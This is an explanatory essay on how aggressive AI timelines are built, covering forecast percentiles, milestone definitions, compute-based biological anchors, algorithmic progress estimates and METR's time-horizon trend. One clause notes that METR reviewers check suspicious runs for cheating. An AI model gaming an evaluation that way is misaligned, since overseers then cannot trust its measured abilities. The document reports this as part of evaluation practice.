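# Judging aggressive AI timelines: trend extrapolation and lists of required abilities

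## What does an aggressive AI timeline claim, and what are the two ways to reach one?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or outperforming top human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. A short, or aggressive, timeline puts that date within a few years. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a much longer timeline, with even odds on AI doing all remote work by 2045. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares these two forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026. He also notes, following the policy researcher Helen Toner, that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline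 meant ten or twenty years, which is about what a "long" one means now.

Forecasters reach such dates mainly by extending a measured trend until it crosses some threshold, or by listing the abilities AI still lacks and estimating when each will arrive.

### A timeline is a spread of dates

A timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which AI might reach a given milestone, with some probability that it never does. Forecasters usually publish it as percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which they see a 10% chance that AI has reached the milestone, the 50th (the median) is the date by which they see a 50% chance, and the 90th is the date by which they see a 90% chance.

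The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its distributions author by author. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
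|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A headline would probably report the middle column, where the three differ by about two years. They hardly differ in the early column, but differ by forty years in the late one. Lifland's distribution is also very lopsided, with 2 years and 7 months between the 10th percentile and the median, and almost 41 years between the median and the 90th. Most AI timelines have this shape because a future event can't happen in the past but can be delayed by any amount.

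Because the distribution is lopsided, the most likely single year (the mode) is earlier than the median. Each of the next few years has a relatively high probability, while the later years have low probabilities that add up to a lot. Ord's example is an earlier forecast of Kokotajlo's, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

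The date in a scenario can differ from its writers' median forecasts. *AI 2027* depicts superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview, Lifland explained that this matched Kokotajlo's median when drafting began, and that by publication the whole team saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, reports that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, that the other authors' medians were later, and that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it "would be annoying". The post suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case.

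When the AI Futures Project released new forecasts at the end of 2025, several newspapers mistakenly compared the old most likely year with the new medians and reported the difference as a shift to later dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) tries to correct this mistake. The criticism is fair, but Kokotajlo's forecast had still moved later, as his median went from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months.

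### Which milestone?

Two people who expect the same future can give dates years apart because they mean different events. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) arranges these events in a sequence.

Automated Coder is the lowest milestone. (*AI 2027* used a stricter coding milestone, Superhuman Coder, which also required the AI to work much faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineer.) *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the next milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The difference between the two milestones is "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning the right things from them, which an AI could lack even if it wrote flawless code.

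The next level is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the group's working test, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States after being placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The highest level is artificial superintelligence, which beats the best humans by twice the margin by which those humans beat the median professional.

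The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly means AI that can do almost everything, and it has no fixed place on this ladder. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term except as a label for the whole set, though it uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in charts of its past forecasts. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which anyone can locate from the valley, though climbers in the thickening mist can't agree on when they entered it. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing AI already qualifies. AGI has already arrived by that definition, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" conveys very little unless the speaker explains what would count.

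Around the start of 2026, Lifland's median forecast was mid-2032 for Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI. Someone who took both as dates for "AGI" would mistake the two-and-a-half-year gap between these milestones for a contradiction.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for when they could do the same for every occupation. Convergence Analysis, reviewing timeline forecasts in 2024, observed that the two definitions describe nearly the same thing, and that a gap of more than 60 years had appeared in all three rounds of the survey. Perhaps some respondents took "full automation of labour" to mean that employers had replaced people, even though the instructions were to think about feasibility. Whatever the reason, a small change of wording moved the median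 by 69 years, so the survey is weak evidence against an aggressive timeline, and earlier medians would have been equally weak evidence for one.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to a threshold. For example, suppose someone needs £20,000 for a house deposit and has saved £14,000. If their balance has grown by £500 a month for the past two years, they will reach the deposit in another year at that rate.

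The calculation is simple, and the only risk is in its two assumptions, that the saving will continue and that £20,000 will still be enough to buy the house. Losing a job would end the saving, and a rise in house prices would make £20,000 too little, which the bank statements would not show.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project did the same calculation with AI company revenue. The leading AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. Six more years of such growth would multiply their revenue by roughly 4,750, to nearly $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, which is about the size of the world economy. The reasoning is that AI able to do most of the world's work would earn most of the world's income. The group gives the result some weight but not much, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off and nobody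 knows what revenue would mark the arrival of AGI.

Direct measures of ability also leave it unclear what level an AI must reach. Forecasters watch the trend in time horizon most closely. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. Kokotajlo, who expects short timelines, asked in that same December post whether Automated Coder would need a horizon of one month or of a hundred years. Ord, whose median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, makes the same point in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He says the trend could continue perfectly and still not give a date. Because the two disagree so much about timelines, the worry they share is probably a real one.

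Forecasters often plot AI ability against effective compute instead of time. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If a company uses four times as much computation, and better algorithms need only a quarter as much for the same result, its effective compute grows sixteenfold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, with a factor of 25 from better algorithms and about 300,000 from more computation. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months.

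*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the algorithmic gain from a new training method by comparing it with an old method that uses an amount of computation C. If the new method performs equally well with only C/f(C), its gain is f(C). The gain is a function of C because an innovation may be worth far more in a huge training run than in a small one, so a multiplier measured at one scale may not hold at another. "Equally well" also has to refer to a particular test, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that effective compute has no definition until someone picks a test.

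### Listing what is missing

The house buyer could instead list everything that has to happen before moving day: the buyer must save the deposit, a bank must approve a mortgage, a seller must accept the offer, and a surveyor must find no serious fault. The buyer then estimates a date for each item, and the latest of those dates is the forecast for moving in. This is a milestone forecast. It includes obstacles that a savings curve cannot show.

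Forecasting from a list of required abilities assumes that the list is correct and complete. An unnecessary item can make the predicted date too late, and a missing item makes it too early. For example, a predicted date for a house sale can be too late if it allows time for a bank loan but the buyer inherits enough to pay in cash. It will be too early if it overlooks a tenant with a year left on the lease.

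People disagree about which abilities belong on the list for AI at least as much as about when AIs will have them. Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview that Kokotajlo's original estimate of 2027 came from a list with roughly one item, long-horizon agency, which is the ability to keep making progress on a task over a very large number of steps. AIs already seemed very good at everything else. Ord's longer list includes deciding which experiments to run, noticing the important conceptual problems and inventing new architectures, and Ord thinks current systems have yet to demonstrate any of these. By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo had conceded two plausible gaps, in learning continually on the job and in learning from small amounts of data, but wasn't convinced that automating AI research required closing either.

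A list of requirements is what logicians call a conjunction, a claim that several things will all be true. A conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. Working out how probable it is takes one more idea, conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Say the buyer has an 80% chance of getting the mortgage and a 70% chance of the seller accepting. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 80% × 70%, or 56%. But sellers prefer buyers who have a mortgage in place. If the chance of acceptance is 85% with the mortgage and 10% without it, the overall chance of acceptance is still 70%, while the chance of both rises to 80% × 85%, or 68%. AI abilities can be linked in the same way, since an advance that produces one may well help produce the next.

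A detailed scenario is also a conjunction, so it is bound to be improbable as a whole. *AI 2027* gives its AIs one specific set of goals, and Lifland, going from memory, put the chance of that guess being right at perhaps 10% or 20%. A critic can therefore easily show that events are unlikely to unfold as written. That is only weak evidence against the timeline, because superhuman AI could arrive in 2027 even if all the scenario's other details were wrong.

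### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Most aggressive timelines are conditional. The August 2026 percentiles, for example, hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its authors explicitly assumed there would be none. The group's November forecast, that Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, depends on the same condition, and the post announcing it calls for a pause in frontier development, which would violate that condition.

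Ord counts "forecasting 'could' instead of 'will'" among the most common mistakes people make with timelines. Suppose someone accepts Kokotajlo's even odds on Automated Coder by November 2027, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule it out. To avoid the mistake, they should put the chance of it actually happening by then at 50% × 70%, or 35%. If such a slowdown does come and there is no Automated Coder by November 2027, that won't count against Kokotajlo's forecast, because the forecast didn't cover that case.

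## How does an argument from computing power reach a date?

The oldest way to get an AI timeline from a trend starts with computing power. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI with the target ability, projects how much the largest training run will use in each future year, and looks for the year when the projected amount passes the required amount.

### The calculation

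The projected quantity is effective compute, which has three factors:

E(t) = S(t) × H(t) × A(t)

S is the money a developer spends on the largest training run in year t, H is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) a dollar buys, and A is the gain from better algorithms. Nobody knows the required amount, R, so the forecaster gives it a probability distribution. The chance of having the ability by year t is then the chance that R is at most E(t).

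Suppose the largest run of 2026 uses 10²⁷ operations. Spending doubles every year, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, and algorithms get 3.3 times more efficient. Since 2 × 1.5 × 3.3 is about 10, effective compute grows tenfold a year. Here is how that turns one forecaster's beliefs about R into dates:

| Year | Effective compute of the largest run | Forecaster's probability that this is enough |
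|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10²⁸ | 10% |
| 2029 | 10³⁰ | 30% |
| 2031 | 10³² | 50% |
| 2034 | 10³⁵ | 70% |
| 2039 | 10⁴⁰ | 90% |

The median is 2031. But the right-hand column is only the forecaster's opinion about R, held before looking at any trend, and the growth rates just convert that opinion into years.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, underestimating R by a factor of a thousand makes the forecast date only three years too early. A mistake about the growth rate can matter more. If tenfold growth takes two years instead of one, the median moves from 2031 to 2036.

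The forecast should also change when a training run doesn't produce the ability. If a run of 10³⁰ finishes in 2029 and the ability isn't there, the forecaster has to remove the 30% of the distribution at or below 10³⁰ and rescale the rest. The chance of success by 2031 falls from 50% to (50 − 30)/70, or about 29%.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based her estimate of R on the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, which she put at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. That figure came from a companion report by Joseph Carlsmith, who thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible.

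The brain's speed doesn't say how much computation it takes to train something like a brain. Cotra therefore used six different comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it assumes training will require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback on its work within seconds or minutes | 20% |
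| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of these is enough. The lifetime anchor is the lowest and the easiest to work out. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is the highest, at roughly 10⁴¹ operations, which is 17 orders of magnitude more.

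The three neural network anchors get most of the weight. They assume a model about the size of the brain and use the measured relationship between model size and data needs to estimate how many examples it must learn from. Feedback time matters because a model that gets feedback on a plan only after a month needs a month's worth of computation for each example.

Cotra then projected the three factors of effective compute. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, until it hit a ceiling of about 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. These projections gave a median date of around 2050.

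In August 2022 Cotra revised that median to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. Cotra was now forecasting a less demanding milestone, AI that could automate enough research to bring about everything else, and had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough. The most careful compute forecast of its time therefore moved by ten years largely because Cotra rethought R, without any new measurements of the brain.

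### Does the brain's computation matter at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* in December 2021. His main objection is that the computation a task needs depends on the algorithm, and nobody knows the algorithm for general intelligence. The figure for the brain applies only to the brain's own algorithm. A different algorithm could need a tiny fraction of that computation, and a bad one could fail with any amount.

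Yudkowsky compares the argument from computing power to one from electrical power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be silly to predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The brain's power consumption has no bearing on when someone will work out how to build a mind.

Yudkowsky also discusses earlier forecasts of this kind. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹³ operations per second, and expected a supercomputer that fast by around 2010. Supercomputers had reached that speed by then, but human-level AI had not arrived. Yudkowsky suspects that such forecasts mostly reflect a habit of placing AI about thirty years away, as Cotra's median did. He was not arguing for longer timelines, since he expected AI sooner than Cotra's median because new ideas could sharply reduce the computing power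 required at any time.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied later that month that the report works better for setting bounds than for pinpointing a date. It estimates what it would cost to build advanced AI by brute force with existing methods, and it doesn't assume that AI will work like a brain. If brute force would work at some price, a cleverer algorithm can only make the date earlier.

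That answers the 20-watt comparison well, because nobody has a method for turning extra watts into intelligence, whereas training larger networks on more computation had been producing more capable AIs for a decade. But the bound is only as credible as the claim that existing methods would be enough. The evolution anchor depends least on current methods, since evolution did produce human intelligence, but its 10⁴¹ operations are far too many to be a useful limit.

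Daniel Kokotajlo had already suggested a way to make the argument without referring to the brain. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) is about what people could build with 2020's ideas and a trillion times the computation of 2020's largest training runs. Anyone who answers "probably transformative AI" has put most of their probability on R being within twelve orders of magnitude of those runs, and the usual calculation then gives dates. This version makes the forecaster's judgment about R explicit, whereas the biological version can make that judgment look like a measurement.

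Yudkowsky was right that the argument can't pinpoint a date. The brain figures are too loose to favor 2040 over 2030 or 2060. The assumption that has aged worst, though, is the rate of algorithmic progress. If better algorithms halve the computing power required every two and a half years, they are worth a factor of 16 over a decade. If they halve it every eight months, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* later measured, they are worth a factor of about 33,000. That difference alone adds more than three orders of magnitude to effective compute by 2030, and Cotra could already have seen much of it as a possibility in the image recognition data she had in 2020.

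### The inputs in 2026

Researchers can estimate the supply of computing power fairly well, because chip companies report their sales. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI adds that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before sales of next-generation chips appear in Nvidia's accounts.

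The total stock of computing power has grown faster than new sales, which have grown 2.5-fold a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its growth is faster because it still reflects the 2023 surge in sales. If new sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow toward that rate.

Individual training runs have grown faster still. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. In December 2026, Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run trends, used Epoch's database to put the growth for notable AI models of all kinds at 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate in that database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,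 released in September 2026.

That record is surprisingly low. Epoch's estimate for the earlier record holder, xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶. Fivefold annual growth would have raised the record more than sixfold over the next fourteen months, but it less than doubled. There could be a larger run without a public estimate, since about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Still, extending the fivefold line through 2026 assumes a growth rate that the latest public estimates don't show.

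Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that nearly agree: the eight-month halving time, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and researchers' estimate of around threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale and got about sixfold a year. Over five years, threefold annual progress compounds to a factor of 243, and sixfold to a factor of 7,776.

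Small experiments give an even lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of the public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

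These models each used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred million times fewer than GPT-6 Astra, which probably explains much of the gap. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the apparent progress came from a handful of innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Patel and Han make the related point about their own result that much research on model design went into keeping very large runs from breaking down, which doesn't help in a small run.

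Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this affects the measurement. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3. If the company also trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations, and the old algorithms could match that one with 2.5 × 10²⁵, the measured gain is 2.5. Davidson guesses that the bias is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time.

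The formula for a compute forecast is too simple because it multiplies hardware and algorithms as if they were separate, when part of the algorithmic gain exists only because the hardware grew. A forecast that assumes algorithms will keep improving at the historical rate after growth in computation stops will project progress that is too fast. Tadepalli (2026) stresses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers also need computation to test their ideas.

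### The training runs were smaller than outsiders thought

Until December 2026, most outside forecasters had to guess how much computation went into Claude, Anthropic's series of models. Then Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years.

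An earlier hint came in March 2025, when Willison (2025) reproduced a note in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger. Most of the next year's models were still below 10²⁶ operations.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification that the figure covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from trial and error on tasks such as coding. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment under the post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more computation. Kaplan's statement therefore shows that a company can advance the frontier with roughly a tenth of the computation of the largest estimated run, but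 not that the very best Claude models are small.

Anthropic was not short of computing power either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An H100 chip does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for around $2 an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. At its current rate, Anthropic spends that in under two days. The company could have paid for much larger training runs but evidently found better uses for the money, such as experiments and serving customers.

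This weakens the compute argument because less of the progress now comes from physical computation, which outsiders measure best, and more comes from better algorithms, which they measure worst. It also suggests that some estimates of algorithmic progress were too low. Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models' abilities to the amount of computation that went into them. If they overestimated the computation in the newest models, they underestimated how much the algorithms had improved. Correcting this would favor shorter timelines, though it would be hard to say by how much without Anthropic's unpublished figures.

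Even perfect figures for training computation would not be enough to predict a model's abilities. Computation reliably predicts pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Reinforcement learning accounted for the difference.

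In OpenAI's figures for 13 models, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Radar Digital notes that measured capabilities haven't sped up to match, and researchers don't yet agree on why. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so some of the drop may be specific to that kind of text. For now, forecasters can't convert a faster fall in loss into an earlier date.

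### What limits on chips, power and money can tell a forecaster

Physical computation can't keep growing at this rate for long. Anthropic's spending on computing has risen about fourfold a year, to an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Three more years of that growth would bring it to more than $2.5 trillion a year, around 8% of the American economy. The supply of chips is also a limit. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of new chips that the largest run uses doubles every year.

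Money for expansion is already getting tight. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, draw down savings or raise money from investors to keep expanding. AI chips also draw tens of gigawatts of power, comparable to New York State's usage. Even so, Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so construction doesn't seem to have reached a limit yet.

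Data could also run short. Better data may have been the largest source of efficiency gains at small scale, but companies can filter the existing internet only so well. Patel and Han didn't test whether text written by AI can make up the shortfall. They have no particular reason to think progress will stall, but they consider the question crucial.

These limits can delay the median date or leave it unchanged, depending on where R lies relative to the level of compute at which growth slows, so they don't by themselves show that aggressive timelines are wrong. In the worked example, suppose growth drops from tenfold a year to twofold once effective compute reaches 10³⁰ in 2029. The median then moves from 2031 to about 2036. If the slowdown comes in 2031 instead, the median doesn't move, but the 70% mark moves from 2034 to about 2041.

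Limits to scaling give some support to the view that AI will come either soon or much later. Developers are now increasing effective compute by orders of magnitude quickly, but they can't keep up that pace indefinitely. Someone who is very unsure about R should therefore give each of the next few years a higher probability than each year after the slowdown. This is one reason so many forecasts have a long right-hand tail.

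Compute trends alone are useful for ruling out particular forecasts. For example, a training run of 10³² physical operations in 2028 would need 100,000 times GPT-6 Astra's estimated total in about two years, and nobody will have enough chips for that. The trends can also rule out low values of R. Language models passed the lifetime anchor's raw figure of 10²⁴ operations around 2022 without causing anything like a second Industrial Revolution, so whatever probability a forecaster had put on that amount being enough has to move to higher values.

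Chip sales figures can't show that R, the amount of computing power required, is within reach, because they would be the same whether the next tenfold increase is enough or another million-fold increase is needed. A forecaster who wants to defend a date in the next few years needs other evidence. The obvious source is what models can already do, using measures such as time horizon or a combined benchmark score.

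## How does a trend in measured ability reach a date?

A forecaster who extends a trend in ability doesn't have to guess how much computation the ability requires. The time horizons that forecasters follow come from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. The professionals have never seen the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be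 faster.

METR then runs the AI on each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The AI will usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR summarizes this decline with a logistic curve, which gives the probability p that the AI succeeds on a task of length t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α depends on how capable the AI is, and β on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of task length, so doubling from one hour to two counts the same as doubling from ten hours to twenty.

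The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5. The left side of the equation is then zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. METR gets the 80% horizon from the same curve, at p = 0.8. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model should have about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task.

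An AI with a two-hour horizon can succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them, and AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

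### From seven months to less than four

METR first published the trend in March 2025, using 170 tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a similar trend for the 80% horizon, which was roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon.

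In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

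The agreement in the top row is less reassuring than it looks because METR reused its old estimates for pre-2023 models. The two sets also share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent replications, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

In the middle row, the doubling time fell by a fifth with mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better, but the change shows that the earlier doubling time was not reliable to within a few days.

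By the spring, the new tasks were also nearly too easy to measure the models' ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The update keeps the old tasks and adds much longer ones, as well as open-ended tasks on which models still do worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such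 as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The faster rate describes the last two years much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. With a seven-month doubling time, the best horizon would have been between six and seven hours when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Reaching a work week, about 40 hours, in those 19 months takes more than five doublings, or one about every 3.6 months. The seven-month figure is still useful for estimating what would happen if progress fell back to its long-run average.

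### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation takes one line:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose the best model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, roughly the most that METR could then measure. A work-month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it takes 3.4 doublings. That is 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours, so reaching it takes 7 doublings, which is 25 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower one.

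The trend takes longer to reach the same target if the AI must succeed 80% of the time. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, it starts at about 3.2 hours and needs 2.3 more doublings.

| Target | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month, 50% success | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| One work-month, 80% success | December 2027 | July 2029 |
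| One work-year, 50% success | April 2028 | April 2030 |
| One work-year, 80% success | December 2028 | August 2031 |

These dates all start from the same measurement but span more than four years. The choice of target can matter as much as the slope of the trend. For a work-month at 50%, using the slower trend makes the date a year later. On the faster trend, changing the target from a work-month to a work-year adds 13 months, and raising the threshold from 50% to 80% adds another eight months.

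METR's 2025 paper used a threshold of one work-month. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes two reasons for this. An AI that did better than most knowledgeable people could in a month on the same task could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee takes to become useful, so such an AI could perhaps learn a job the same way. These are sensible reasons to care about a month, but they don't show that a company could replace its programmers with an AI that has a one-month horizon on METR's tasks.

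The human time horizon doesn't work as the target either. The people in METR's experiments had a horizon of only about one hour by the formal definition, because they tended to give up on tasks they couldn't solve. The AI Futures Project reasonably attributes this to how long people will work on artificial tasks for limited pay. Outside such experiments, people finish projects that take years.

The required reliability is also hard to choose. Few employers would be happy with a programmer who fails one task in five, so even 80% may be too low. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. It expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike.

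Still, if growth is exponential, even an enormous target doesn't add many years. Kokotajlo's upper figure for Automated Coder is a hundred work-years instead of one month. That is 200,000 hours, or 13.6 doublings from 16 hours. With a 3.6-month doubling time, those doublings take 49 months, until April 2030, so an error of a factor of 1,200 in the target changes the date by only about three years. With a seven-month doubling time, the trend reaches the same target in early 2034.

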